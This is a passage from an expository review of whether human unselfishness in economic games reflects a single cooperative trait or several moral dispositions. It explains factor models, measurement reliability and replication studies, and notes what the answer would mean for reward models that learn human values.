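# One Cooperative Trait or Several Moral Dispositions: The Structure of Human Unselfishness and What It Means for Modelling Human Values

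## The question and the games used to study it

In experiments by economists and psychologists, unselfish behaviour means giving up money or effort in a way that benefits others or upholds a norm. It includes generosity, such as sharing a windfall with a stranger, and punishment, such as spending one's own money to make a cheat worse off. Suppose two people each receive $10. Ruth gives $5 to a stranger and never pays to punish anyone. Karl gives strangers nothing, but spends $5 to cut the earnings of someone who treated a third person unfairly. A score that added up their sacrifices would be $5 for both, and would be little help in predicting what either will do next.

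Researchers disagree about whether a better single number exists. Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand proposed in 2014 that people have a "cooperative phenotype", a general trait that gives them a stable tendency to give up something of their own to benefit others across many situations. Reigstad, Strømland and Tinghög found support for this in *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype* (2017), where choices in different games correlated among more than 7,000 people in four countries. Theories of "strong reciprocity" go further, holding that a single tendency leads people both to cooperate and to punish those who break norms. If these theories are right, Ruth and Karl should both be unusual.

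They are quite ordinary if unselfishness consists of several moral dispositions, each a stable tendency towards one kind of moral conduct, such as giving, telling the truth or punishing unfairness. Chierchia, Parianen Lesemann and colleagues (2017), in *Caring Cooperators and Powerful Punishers*, scored each participant separately on cooperation and punishment. *Cooperative and conformist behavioural preferences predict the dual dimensions of political ideology* (2023) also reduces behaviour in a large set of games to these two preferences. Ruth and Karl would be in opposite corners of a plot of the two scores, with no natural way to rank one above the other.

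A third answer is that people have a single motive that works through many norms. Capraro and Perc (2021), in *Mathematical foundations of moral preferences*, argue that people want to do what they personally believe is right in a given situation, beyond any concern for the money at stake. Perhaps Ruth believes that people ought to share and that retribution is ugly, while Karl believes that he owes strangers nothing and that cheats should pay. The two could care equally about doing right. One number might then describe how much each of them cares, but predicting their behaviour would also require knowing what each thinks is right, which Capraro and Perc expect to vary along several dimensions. Correlations between games may therefore look much the same whether people have several dispositions or one motive and several norms.

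The answer matters for AI systems that learn people's values from their choices. Developers often train a reward model, which predicts from people's choices or ratings which outputs or outcomes they prefer. If one trait produces all unselfish conduct, a record of Ruth's donations is decent evidence about how she would want a cheat treated. If giving and punishing are separate dispositions, the donations are almost no evidence about that, and developers also need data on punishment. If people follow personal norms, even a long record of choices can mislead, because the same person may choose differently when a change of wording alters what seems right. Capraro and Perc propose using their mathematical account of moral preferences in AI to help it deal with the complexity of human morality and imitate human decisions more closely.

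### Giving and cooperating

Most of the evidence comes from economic games, which are short decision tasks with fixed rules and real money. Thielmann, Böhm and colleagues (2021) point out in *Economic Games* that anyone can claim to be generous in a questionnaire, but a player has to give up money to look generous in a game. The stakes are often small. In *Cooperative phenotype predicts climate change belief and pro-environmental behaviour* (2022), 100 points were worth NZ$3.50. Players are usually strangers who meet once and anonymously, so they can't build a reputation or expect a favour in return. Researchers compare what people do with what someone who wanted only money would do. They judge selfishness by payoffs alone, so a person who gives to feel better still counts as unselfish.

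The dictator game is the simplest. One player, the dictator, receives a sum of money and decides how much to give to a recipient, who has no say. Someone who wanted only money would give nothing. Dictators give about 30% on average, according to Thielmann and colleagues, but around a third keep everything, a third give some but less than half, and a third give half or more. Researchers use the amount given to measure altruism, meaning concern for another person's welfare that does not depend on anything that person has done.

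In the public goods game, each player in a group decides how much of their own money to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among all players, including those who contributed nothing. If each of N players starts with e and the multiplier is m, a player who contributes g ends with e − g + mG/N, where G is the group's total contribution. The multiplier is larger than 1 but smaller than N, so each dollar contributed increases the group's total earnings but reduces the contributor's own. For example, suppose four players start with $10 each and the pot is doubled. If all contribute everything, each ends with $20. If one contributes nothing and the others contribute everything, the $30 in the pot becomes $60, everyone receives $15, and the player who contributed nothing ends with $25. If nobody contributes, each keeps $10. Researchers usually measure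 cooperation in groups by how much players contribute. Thielmann and colleagues put the average at roughly 40% of the starting sum. *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (Perc, Jordan and colleagues, 2017) puts it nearer half for games played only once, and reports that the most common choices are to contribute nothing and to contribute everything.

The prisoner's dilemma reduces the same problem to two players, who choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In the example that Thielmann and colleagues use, both earn 5 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 7 and the cooperator 1. Each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does (7 rather than 5, or 3 rather than 1), yet two defectors earn less than two cooperators. Put more simply, each player starts with 3 and can give up 2 so that the other gets 4. Cooperation in this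 game therefore measures how willing people are to give up something for a partner's larger benefit. About 47% of players cooperate on average, but the rate in individual studies ranges from 5% to 97%. Because the rate varies so much, one version of one game is a poor basis for judging a person's character.

In the trust game, a trustor decides how much money to send to a trustee, the experimenter usually triples it, and the trustee decides how much to send back. Suppose both start with $10 and the trustor sends $5. The trustee now has $25. If the trustee returns $6, the trustor finishes with $11 and the trustee with $19. Researchers use the trustor's transfer as a measure of trust and the trustee's return as a measure of trustworthiness. The trustee is in nearly the same position as a dictator in the dictator game, except that the trustee received money because the trustor took a risk.

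### Punishing and telling the truth

In the ultimatum game, as in the dictator game, a proposer offers a split of, say, $10, but the responder can refuse, and then neither gets anything. A responder who turns down an offer of $2 gives up $2 and costs the proposer $8. Someone who wanted only money would accept any offer above zero. Real responders almost always reject offers below 10% of the sum and hardly ever reject offers of 40% or more. Experimenters often ask responders in advance how they would reply to every possible offer, which shows the smallest offer each person would accept.

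Capraro and Perc treat the rejection of a low offer as "altruistic punishment", a form of norm-enforcing punishment in which someone pays to reduce the payoff of a person who acted unfairly. This interpretation is reasonable but not certain. Perc and colleagues distinguish punishment, which targets a person who broke a norm, from spite, which targets a competitor in order to come out ahead. Rejecting an offer of $2 could be either, since it also eliminates the proposer's $6 lead. It could also be retaliation, because the responder is the person who was treated badly.

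In a third-party punishment game, the person who can punish has not been harmed. A dictator divides money with a recipient while an observer, who has money of their own and no stake in the split, watches. The observer may then pay to take money away from the dictator. In one possible version, the observer has $5 and can remove $3 from the dictator for every $1 spent. If the dictator keeps all $10 and the observer spends $2, the observer ends with $3, the dictator with $4 and the recipient still with nothing. Because nobody gains money from the punishment, researchers take the amount spent as a measure of willingness to enforce norms for others. People generally punish more readily when they are the ones harmed.

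The sender-receiver game is used to study honesty. The sender alone learns some information, such as a number, and reports it to the receiver, who does nothing in the simplest version. A true report leads to one pair of payments and a false report to another, and only the sender knows both. If the truth pays each player $5, a lie that would pay the sender $7 and the receiver $2 is a "black lie". A sender who stays honest gives up $2 and leaves the receiver $3 better off, but might do so out of dislike of lying or just out of care for the receiver. An "altruistic white lie" would pay the sender less and the receiver more, and a "spiteful lie" would leave both worse off. The most informative case is the "Pareto white lie", which benefits both, for example by paying each $6. No concern for anybody's earnings could explain telling the truth here, so researchers can take honesty in this version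 as a measure of aversion to lying itself.

### Choices that might pay

Some of these choices cost money whatever anyone else does, and others can be profitable. Rand (2016), in *Cooperation, Fast and Slow*, separated "pure" cooperation, which is not in a person's interest, from "strategic" cooperation, which can earn that person the most. Capraro and Perc extend the distinction to unselfish behaviour in general. They call a choice purely unselfish if it brings the chooser no monetary gain under any belief about what others will do, and strategically unselfish if it may be the most profitable choice when others respond well.

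A trustor may send money out of generosity or in the hope of making a profit. If a trustor sends all of a $10 stake, the trustee receives $30. The trustor ends up with $15, a profit of $5, if the trustee returns half, and with nothing if the trustee returns nothing. To break even, the trustor needs a third back. Thielmann and colleagues report that trustees return about 37% of the tripled sum on average, or roughly $1.11 for every dollar sent. Trusting a stranger is therefore a slightly profitable gamble on average, and a greedy optimist may send as much as a generous person. Trustors do send more when they expect more back. If people who send more in the trust game also give more in the dictator game, the reason could be generosity itself, or that generous people tend to expect generosity from others.

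Offers in the ultimatum game have the same problem. Perc and colleagues report that about half of responders reject offers below 30%. At that rate, a proposer who offers $2 out of $10 earns about $4 on average. Offering $4, which hardly anyone refuses, earns nearly $6, so even a proposer with no interest in fairness would choose the larger offer.

When strangers play only once, a dictator's gift, a trustee's return, costly punishment, contributions to a public good and cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma are all purely unselfish. In repeated games, cooperating now can encourage a partner to cooperate later, and people do cooperate more when another round is likely. Even in one-off games, though, what players expect others to do can affect whether they cooperate. A player who defects may care a good deal about others but expect them not to cooperate. A low contribution is therefore weaker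 evidence of selfishness than a dictator's decision to keep everything, which doesn't depend on what anyone else will do.

### Correlation, factor and reliability

To test whether these behaviours share a trait, researchers compare the same people's choices across several games. They use the correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two measures follow a straight-line relationship. It is positive if people who give more as dictators also tend to contribute more to the public good, negative if they tend to contribute less, and near zero if contributions show little tendency to rise or fall with giving. The square of the correlation is the share of the variation in one measure that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for, so a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9%.

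Eight or ten games produce dozens of correlations, which researchers try to summarise using factors. A factor is an unobserved variable that a statistical model uses to account for correlations among several measures. A measure's loading is the strength of its relation to a factor. In a model with one factor and standardised measures, the correlation between two games should equal the product of their loadings. For example, if dictator giving has a loading of 0.6 and public goods contributions have a loading of 0.5, the two should correlate at 0.3. One factor is enough if a single set of loadings reproduces all the correlations reasonably well. If measures of giving correlate with each other, and so do measures of punishment, but the two groups are uncorrelated, the model needs two factors.

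A person who gives $3 today might give $5 next week for no identifiable reason. Reliability is the share of a measure's variance that is not random error, so a measure with a reliability of 0.5 is half noise. Noise pulls correlations towards zero. Under the standard formula, the expected correlation is the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Two dispositions that correlate at 0.6 will therefore appear to correlate at only 0.3 if each game has a reliability of 0.5. A single decision, like a one-question exam, is a noisy measure, so a weak correlation between two one-decision games may mean that they measure different dispositions, or just that both include too few decisions.

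## What it means for several behaviours to share one trait

The claim that several unselfish behaviours share one trait has an exact statistical form, the one-factor model. Each person has some amount of the trait, T. A person's score in a game equals the game's loading times T, plus a remainder peculiar to that game:

x₁ = λ₁T + e₁, x₂ = λ₂T + e₂, and so on for every game.

For example, x₁ could be the amount a person gives in a dictator game and x₂ the amount they contribute to a public good. Researchers rescale the trait and the scores to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, which doesn't affect the correlations. As Shalizi explains in *Factor Models* (2016), the assumptions that could be wrong are mostly about the remainders. A person's remainder in one game must be uncorrelated with the trait and with their remainder in every other game, so that any correlation between scores in two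 games comes from T.

The correlation between two standardised scores is the average of their product across people. Multiplying out x₁x₂ gives λ₁λ₂T² + λ₁Te₂ + λ₂Te₁ + e₁e₂. The last three terms average zero because of the assumptions about remainders, and T² averages 1, so the correlation r₁₂ equals λ₁λ₂, the product of the loadings.

Suppose three games share only one trait, and dictator giving has a loading of 0.8 on it, public goods contributions 0.6 and trustees' returns 0.5. Giving and contributions then correlate at 0.48, giving and returns at 0.40, and contributions and returns at 0.30. Squaring a loading gives the share of a game's variance that comes from the trait, which is 64% for giving, 36% for contributions and 25% for returns. The other three quarters of the variation in trustees' returns has other sources. A correlation of 0.30 between two games is therefore consistent with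 the theory of a general trait.

### Why the test needs four games

Researchers observe the correlations and must calculate the loadings from them. With three games this is easy, since λ₁² = r₁₂r₁₃/r₂₃. In the example that is 0.48 × 0.40/0.30 = 0.64, so λ₁ is 0.8. Unfortunately, the same method works for almost any three positive correlations. Correlations of 0.20, 0.10 and 0.30, for example, would be reproduced perfectly by loadings of about 0.26, 0.77 and 0.39. The method fails only for extreme patterns, such as correlations of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2, which would require λ₁² to be 1.8, although no loading in this model can exceed 1.

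Counting explains why. With p games there are p(p − 1)/2 correlations and p loadings. Three games give three of each, so the loadings can adjust to match whatever the data happen to be. Four games give six correlations and only four loadings, and seven give 21 and seven. With four games, the model therefore rules out most possible sets of correlations. Those it allows satisfy

r₁₂r₃₄ = r₁₃r₂₄ = r₁₄r₂₃,

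because each product equals λ₁λ₂λ₃λ₄. If a fourth game with a loading of 0.4 joins the example, it correlates with the others at 0.32, 0.24 and 0.20, and all three products come to 0.096. Now suppose instead that games 1 and 2 involve giving, games 3 and 4 involve punishing, games of the same type correlate at 0.5, and games of different types correlate at 0.1. The products are 0.25, 0.01 and 0.01, and one trait can't account for the data. Real samples never satisfy the equations exactly, so researchers test whether the discrepancies are larger than chance would produce.

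The psychologist Charles Spearman introduced this test in 1904. He found that schoolchildren's grades in different subjects came close to satisfying the equations, and concluded that a single factor of general intelligence must exist. Shalizi calls the inference fallacious because other processes can produce the same pattern. Larger sets of tests later departed from the equations by more than sampling error could explain, and psychologists responded by adding factors. Spearman's data fitted only without the music grades, which he took to be unrelated to general intelligence. A defender of a general cooperative trait could likewise exclude punishment as unrelated to the trait. That may be correct, but the trait would then no longer cover all unselfish behaviour.

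### Several factors, with or without a general one

In the correlated-factors model, each game depends on one of several dispositions, and people who are high in one disposition may tend to be high or low in another. In the bifactor model, each game depends on a general trait and on a specific disposition shared only with similar games. The general trait and the specific dispositions are uncorrelated. The models differ in how they account for correlations within and between groups of games. In the table, games 1 and 2 involve giving and game 3 involves punishing. The correlation between the two dispositions is φ, a loading on the general trait is g, and a loading on a specific disposition is s.

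| Model | Two giving games | A giving game and a punishing game |
|---|---|---|
| One factor | λ₁λ₂ | λ₁λ₃ |
| Correlated factors | λ₁λ₂ | λ₁λ₃φ |
| Bifactor | g₁g₂ + s₁s₂ | g₁g₃ |

If all loadings are 0.7 and φ is 0.2, games correlate at 0.49 within a group and at about 0.10 between groups. This pattern would be strong evidence against a single factor, but a bifactor model with general loadings of 0.31 and specific loadings of 0.63 produces the same two correlations. Researchers need finer detail to choose between the two models.

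Under the correlated-factors model, the ratio of two giving games' correlations with a third game should be the same whichever third game is used. If contributions correlate twice as strongly with dictator giving as trustees' returns do, they should also correlate twice as strongly with punishment, because both ratios equal the ratio of their loadings. The bifactor model does not require this. Suppose giving, contributions and returns have general loadings of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3 and specific loadings of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6, while punishment has a general loading of 0.5. Contributions then correlate with giving 1.25 times as strongly as returns do (0.45 against 0.36), but twice as strongly with punishment (0.30 against 0.15). Real data with this pattern would be good reason to believe that a general factor influences both giving and punishing. The comparison is of little use if giving and punishing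 are nearly uncorrelated, because the ratio of two tiny correlations is mostly noise.

A general trait could also act indirectly, by producing the dispositions that produce behaviour. Statisticians call this a second-order model. It satisfies the rule about ratios, and *When and why the second-order and bifactor models are distinguishable* (2017) shows that researchers can tell it from a bifactor model only to the degree that the data break such rules. A second-order model is even harder to distinguish from plain correlated factors. Three dispositions, such as giving, honesty and punishing, have only three correlations among them, and a trait above them has three loadings with which to match those correlations. The same counting problem therefore arises for dispositions, and a real test would need at least four of them.

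Comparisons of how well the models fit have often favoured the bifactor model, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. In simulations in *Finding Pure Sub-Models for Improved Differentiation of Bi-Factor and Second-Order Models* (Yang, Spirtes and colleagues, 2017), standard measures of fit usually favoured the correct model when the data were clean. But they tended to favour the bifactor model when the data came from a second-order model with a few stray connections, such as two measures sharing a source of error. In *Reassessing the fitting propensity of factor models*, Bonifay, Cai and colleagues argue that the bifactor model fits so many patterns, including implausible ones, that a good fit is weak evidence for it. They cite hundreds of studies of a general factor in mental illness, in which the model kept fitting although the loadings differed markedly between studies. Bader and Moshagen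 disagreed in 2022, after fitting the common models to three million randomly generated datasets. They attributed the bifactor model's flexibility to its larger number of adjustable quantities, which standard measures of fit can correct for. Bonifay and colleagues reply that these comparisons did not hold that number constant. The bifactor model also needs a lot of data from each person. *Does Cooperation in the Laboratory Reflect the Operation of a Broad Trait?* (McAuliffe, Forster and colleagues, 2018), which used a version of it, required at least three measures for each specific factor.

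Even if researchers agree on the number of factors, they may not be able to say what the factors are. Suppose giving games load 0.7 on a giving factor, punishing games load 0.7 on a punishing factor, and the two factors are uncorrelated. A different pair of uncorrelated factors fits exactly as well. One is a general concern with morality, on which every game loads about 0.5. The other contrasts kindness with severity, and giving games load about 0.5 on it and punishing games about −0.5. The correlation between a giving game and a punishing game is still zero (0.25 − 0.25). Because of this, which Shalizi calls the rotation problem, a factor on which every game loads positively can appear even when giving and punishing are uncorrelated.

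A factor can also reflect distinct types of people rather than differences of degree. If half of all people are sharers who average 0.7 standard deviations above the mean in every game, and the rest average 0.7 below, any two games correlate at 0.49. A continuous trait with loadings of 0.7 would give the same result. Shalizi notes more generally that data from a population with two types of people can have exactly the correlations of a one-factor model, and data from three types can have those of a two-factor model.

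### How error shrinks correlations

The remainder in these models combines random error with stable influences specific to one game, such as a trustor's beliefs about how many strangers are honest. Only the error lowers a game's reliability. Suppose the dispositions behind two games have a variance of 1 each and correlate at 0.6, and the games have reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7. Error increases the variance of the observed scores to 1/0.6 = 1.67 and 1/0.7 = 1.43. Their covariance (the unstandardised version of the correlation) stays at 0.6 because errors in one game are unrelated to anything in the other. The expected correlation is therefore 0.6/√(1.67 × 1.43), or about 0.39, which matches the standard formula, 0.6 × √(0.6 × 0.7). The share of variance that one game predicts in the other falls from 36% to 15%. Even if both games measured the same disposition, they would correlate at only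 0.65.

Researchers can reverse the calculation and divide an observed 0.39 by 0.65 to recover 0.6, but the result depends on the estimates of reliability. If the true reliabilities were 0.8 and 0.9, the same 0.39 would imply a correlation of 0.46. A better solution is to collect more decisions. If one decision has a reliability of 0.5, the average of four similar decisions has a reliability of 0.8, and two dispositions that correlate at 0.6 will then appear to correlate at 0.48 rather than 0.30. However, removing the stable influences peculiar to one game requires decisions from different games, not just more decisions from the same one.

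Error can also inflate a correlation. If people play all the games in one sitting, a passing good mood may make them more generous in each, and the games will look more closely related than they are.

Random error alone cannot make a single trait look like separate dispositions. Unreliability shrinks each game's loading, but each game appears once in each of the products r₁₂r₃₄, r₁₃r₂₄ and r₁₄r₂₃, so all three shrink by the same factor. If they were equal without error, they remain equal with it. Suppose two giving games correlate at 0.5, as do two punishing games, but each giving game correlates with each punishing game at only 0.05. The games are evidently reliable enough to correlate at 0.5 when they measure the same thing. The best estimate of the correlation between the dispositions is therefore 0.05/0.5, or 0.1, and random error cannot explain why it is so far below 1. If the punishing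 games barely correlated even with each other, their low correlation with the giving games would be little evidence of how the dispositions are related.

### Correlations without a common cause

Even if four or more games satisfy the equations, the behaviour in all of them need not come from one trait. The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson realised as early as 1914 that data of this kind do not require a general factor, as Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn recount in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (2009). Thomson was writing about mental tests, but his argument also applies to games.

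Suppose that 500 independent motives affect unselfish behaviour, among them pity, guilt, a taste for equality and a habit of sharing. Because they are independent, knowing how much pity a person feels does not help predict the strength of the other 499. Each game involves a random 40% of the motives, and a person's score is the sum of those 200. If each motive has a variance of 1, each score has a variance of 200. Any two games share about 80 motives (40% of 200), so their scores have a covariance of about 80 and a correlation of about 80/200, or 0.4, even though there is no general trait. If the games involve different proportions p₁ and p₂ of the motives, the correlation is √(p₁p₂), as Tredoux derives in *A Gaggle of g's* (2025). This is again a product of one number for each game, so the equations for four games hold almost exactly when there are many motives.

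Shalizi simulated a version of Thomson's model in which 50 people took 11 tests that drew on 500 independent abilities. In one run, a single factor accounted for 42% of the variance, and a standard statistical test did not reject the one-factor model (p = 0.24). Over 200 runs, the test rejected that model about as rarely as it would if the model were true. Thomson had done a similar simulation by hand in 1916, using cards and dice. *Measuring mental capacity* also concludes that Thomson's model and Spearman's are statistically indistinguishable. The percentage of variance that a factor accounts for doesn't help distinguish them either. Shalizi cites simulations by Peterson in which data not generated by any factor model easily gave figures of 40% or 50%.

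Tredoux objects that Thomson assumed what he set out to avoid. Every element in the pool can contribute to every test, so the pool is itself a general ability divided into parts. The objection has some merit, and for unselfishness it exposes an assumption that could easily be false. The 500 motives produce positive correlations only if they mostly push towards unselfish choices in whichever games they affect. Dislike of hurting people, for example, might increase giving but reduce punishment. If each motive were equally likely to raise or lower the score in each game it affected, the correlations would average zero. Positive correlations therefore suggest that the motives the games share mostly work in the same direction. But they are no evidence that generous people are generous for the same reason, because two people with equal totals could have very different motives.

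Thomson's model has also faced empirical objections in intelligence research. Jensen and Eysenck argued that some very narrow tests have high loadings, although under the model tests that draw on few abilities should have low ones. They added that some seemingly unrelated tests correlate more strongly than closely related ones, and that brain damage sometimes causes very specific impairments. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, doubt that all of these findings are robust. Games allow a similar check. A trustor's choice involves expectations and attitudes to risk as well as concern for the other player, so on Thomson's account it should probably correlate more strongly with other games than a dictator's gift does.

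Separate abilities can also come to correlate because they help each other grow. A good memory makes it easier to learn mental strategies, and good strategies make memory more efficient. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, built a "mutualism" model on this idea, borrowing the mathematics from ecology. Each ability xᵢ grows towards a limit Kᵢ, which differs from person to person, and other abilities speed its growth:

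dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ.

The left side is the rate at which ability i changes. On the right, aᵢ sets the pace of growth, the first term slows growth as the ability approaches its limit Kᵢ, and Mᵢⱼ is how strongly ability j helps ability i. Growth stops when xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ, so each ability ends above its own limit by an amount that depends on all the others.

The simulation had 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. The limits averaged 3 and were uncorrelated, so high potential in one ability did not predict high potential in another. Without mutual help, the abilities remained uncorrelated in adulthood. When every M was 0.05, each ability settled at about 12 on average, the correlations rose to around 0.5, and a single factor fitted the data well. The result held when some of the influences were zero or slightly negative. When all the influences are equal, the model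 implies exactly the same correlations as a one-factor model with equal loadings, so correlations alone cannot distinguish the two. But if each ability helps only its neighbours in a circle, no factor model is equivalent to it.

Unselfish behaviour might develop in this way. Someone who often shares may find that others reciprocate, become more trusting as a result, and so get more practice at cooperating. If so, the correlations between behaviours should be weak in young children and grow stronger with age, and training one behaviour should also strengthen others. In the simulated population, raising one ability's limit by 1 would eventually raise that ability by 1.14 and each of the other 15 by 0.19. In a one-factor model, changing one behaviour without changing the trait leaves the others unchanged. Experiments that change one behaviour and then measure the rest can therefore help distinguish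 the two explanations in a way that correlations from a single session cannot.

### Common causes and composites

All of these explanations treat the general trait as a possible cause of behaviour, but a general score can also be legitimate without causing anything. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues contrast a set of mediocre thermometers with an economic index. The temperature causes all the thermometer readings, and averaging them gives a better estimate of it. An economic index summarises how well many companies are doing but does not cause their success.

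In *The Prospects and Challenges of Measuring a Person's Overall Moral Goodness*, Sun and Schwitzgebel (2025) apply the distinction to morality. They compare overall morality to socioeconomic status, which researchers usually calculate from income, education, occupational prestige and wealth. A pay rise increases a person's status without giving that person a degree. Overall morality might likewise be a composite of fairness, loyalty, compassion and other qualities, in which case it could exist even if these were completely uncorrelated. A utilitarian, for example, might want to add up the good and bad consequences of everything a person does, whether or not people who do one kind of good tend to do another. A finding that giving and punishing are unrelated would refute a common cause of both, but not a composite that includes them.

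A composite, however, explains nothing about its parts and may predict little beyond them. It correlates with them simply because it contains them. The average of two uncorrelated, standardised scores correlates with each at 0.71, and the average of four correlates with each at 0.5. If a researcher averaged giving and punishing and then reported that both "load" on general unselfishness, the result would only reflect how the score was calculated. The $5 totals that made Ruth and Karl equal are a composite of this kind.

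Adding a game also affects composites and common causes differently. If a trait causes behaviour in many games, adding another gives a better estimate of the same trait, and the correlations show how much weight to give it. Adding a game to a composite changes what the total means. Someone has to decide whether truth-telling belongs in it and how much honesty should count relative to generosity, which assumes that different virtues can be compared.

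## Evidence for a general cooperative trait

The best-known evidence that one trait lies behind several kinds of cooperation comes from a 2014 paper by Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand, *Humans display a 'cooperative phenotype' that is domain general and temporally stable*. They recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. In the main experiment, 576 people each made eight decisions in games with strangers, playing each game once.

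Four of the decisions were cooperative. Dictators had 100 points, as did each player in a four-person public goods game. Trustors could send either 50 points or nothing, and trustees chose how much of the tripled sum to return. *The NZAVS Economic Decisions Project* (Claessens, 2020) reprints the instructions, which a New Zealand team later used word for word.

Three more decisions measured norm-enforcing punishment. Players named the smallest offer they would accept in an ultimatum game. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player could give up 30 points so that the other received 60, and could then pay to punish a partner who had refused. In a third-party game, one player could take 50 points from another but gain only 30, and an observer could pay to punish the taker. In the last two games, each point spent on punishment removed 5 from the person punished. The eighth decision measured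 competitiveness through a bid in an all-pay auction, where everyone pays their bid but only the highest bidder wins.

The four cooperative decisions correlated with one another at 0.41 on average and the three punishment decisions at 0.23, but cooperation hardly correlated with punishment and was unrelated to competitiveness. Peysakhovich and colleagues then ran an exploratory factor analysis, in which researchers do not specify in advance which decisions share a factor. As McAuliffe and colleagues recount, the cooperative decisions loaded on one factor and the punishment decisions on another. Peysakhovich and colleagues called the first factor the cooperative phenotype, although they did not regard the cooperation games as interchangeable.

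Among 497 people, those who cooperated more in games also did more to help in a task outside them, where helping took effort instead of money. Relationships of this kind were not always strong. The smallest significant correlation in the 2014 data between cooperation in games and cooperation outside them was 0.15, which accounts for about 2% of the variance. Claessens, Sibley and colleagues used this figure to plan their sample for *Cooperative phenotype predicts economic conservatism, policy views, and political party support*.

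### What a correlation of 0.41 implies

If the four cooperative decisions load equally on one factor, each loading is √0.41, or about 0.64. The factor then accounts for 41% of the variance in each decision. The other 59% comes from random error and influences specific to one game, which matter less when several decisions are averaged. The reliability of an average of k decisions that correlate at r is kr/(1 + (k − 1)r). With k = 4 and r = 0.41, this is 1.64/2.23, or about 0.74. That average would correlate with the trait at about 0.86.

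The paper reports that its factor analysis explained 79% of the variance. This is most likely a share of the variance that the decisions have in common, which some statistical programs report by default. It can't be a share of the total variance, which is 8 for eight standardised decisions. The cooperative factor accounts for about 0.41 of the variance in each of four decisions, or 1.64 in all. By the same reasoning, a punishment factor accounts for 0.23 in each of three, or 0.69. Together they explain 2.33 out of 8, or 29%, and the figure would be only 42% even if they predicted the auction bids perfectly. As a share of the common variance, these rough figures would give the cooperative factor 1.64/2.33, or 70%. In New Zealand, Claessens and colleagues found that two components explained 44% of the total variance in seven of the same decisions, using a method that usually gives higher percentages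 than factor analysis.

The missing correlation between cooperation and punishment is informative even though single decisions are noisy. If the punishment decisions all have the same loading, it is √0.23, or about 0.48. If the same trait explained both kinds of behaviour, a cooperative decision and a punishment decision should correlate at about 0.64 × 0.48, or 0.31. With 576 people, sampling error in a correlation is typically about 0.04, so Peysakhovich and colleagues would almost certainly have detected a correlation that large. They could have missed a weak relationship, because two dispositions that correlate at 0.2 would produce a correlation of only 0.06 between single decisions.

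### Other games and other countries

The largest replication is by Reigstad and colleagues. Most of its participants belonged to the Norwegian Citizen Panel, which recruits by letter from the national population register. In the first wave, 5,244 people decided how to divide 2,000 kroner and 605 played a public goods game. About four months later, 1,079 played a prisoner's dilemma and 1,060 played a second dictator game, in which other players could punish whoever shared least. The sums were large, but the researchers paid out only a few randomly drawn decisions.

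The six correlations among these four measures range from 0.05 to 0.25 and average 0.17, less than half the American figure. If all four measures loaded equally on one factor, each loading would be about 0.41, and the factor would account for only 17% of the variance in each decision. The correlations are still compatible with a single factor. The three products that should be equal in a one-factor model are 0.026, 0.011 and 0.033, and sampling error could easily produce differences of this size. But correlations this small are only a weak test of the model.

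Reigstad and colleagues also analysed data from 1,101 people in three other samples. Giving in the dictator game and contributions in the public goods game correlated at 0.31 among American adults, 0.13 among Austrian students and 0.12 among Swedish students. After a strict correction for multiple comparisons, the combined correlation of 0.21 was statistically significant, but the American correlation was the only significant one among the individual samples. Reigstad and colleagues cite Yamagishi and colleagues' 2013 study in Japan as further evidence that cooperative behaviour correlates across games.

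Reigstad and colleagues' results on punishment are weaker evidence than those from 2014, because punishment was free in their experiment and only 95 people had both punished and played the public goods game. Willingness to punish correlated at only 0.04 to 0.05 with giving in the first dictator game, public goods contributions and cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. It correlated at 0.27 with sharing in the dictator game that allowed punishment. Reigstad and colleagues suggest that people who punish expect others to punish too, and share more in that game to protect themselves.

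In New Zealand, Claessens and colleagues recruited 926 people from a panel based on the electoral roll. Most of the cooperative decisions correlated positively with one another, at 0.07 to 0.33, as did the punishment decisions, at 0.10 to 0.49. A model with separate cooperation and punishment factors fitted well, and the two factors correlated at −0.20, so more cooperative people were slightly less inclined to punish. The study also included a stag hunt, in which four players each choose whether to contribute 30 points to a project. The project succeeds only if all four contribute, so nobody can exploit the others. The stag hunt still loaded on the cooperation factor, but it can't distinguish between most people because 91% of them contributed.

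*Cooperation is not rewarded by friendship* (2025) measured four decisions by about 400 school students. Dictators' gifts correlated at 0.61 with trustors' transfers, while public goods contributions correlated at only 0.19 to 0.34 with the other decisions. The paper presents this as support for a distinction between generosity and cooperation. But the results are also close to what a single factor requires, which is that multiplying the two correlations for each way of splitting the four decisions into pairs gives the same product. The three products are about 0.12, 0.12 and 0.16. The public goods game may just have been a poorer measure of the same trait, since loadings of around 0.8 for dictator giving and 0.4 for contributions would account for most of the difference in correlations.

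### The same payoffs in a different form

A low correlation between behaviour in two games could come from differences in their payoffs or in their presentation. Mullett, McDonald and Brown (2020) separated the two in *Cooperation in public goods games predicts behaviour in incentive-matched binary dilemmas* by giving a public goods game and a two-choice dilemma the same payoffs.

Suppose two players have 20 points each and can contribute to a shared pot, which the experimenter multiplies by 1.4 and divides equally. If both contribute 20, each ends with 28. If both contribute 5, each ends with 22. If one contributes 20 and the other 5, they end with 17.5 and 32.5. An experimenter can also present these outcomes as a prisoner's dilemma, without mentioning a pot or contributions. Anyone who cares only about how much money each player gets should make the same choice in both versions. Mullett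 and colleagues compared the two versions using the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt and a "hawk-dove" game, in which the best reply to a defector is to cooperate. In the contribution version, participants chose how much to contribute for each possible average contribution by the others. In the other version, they chose whether to cooperate with people who had already cooperated.

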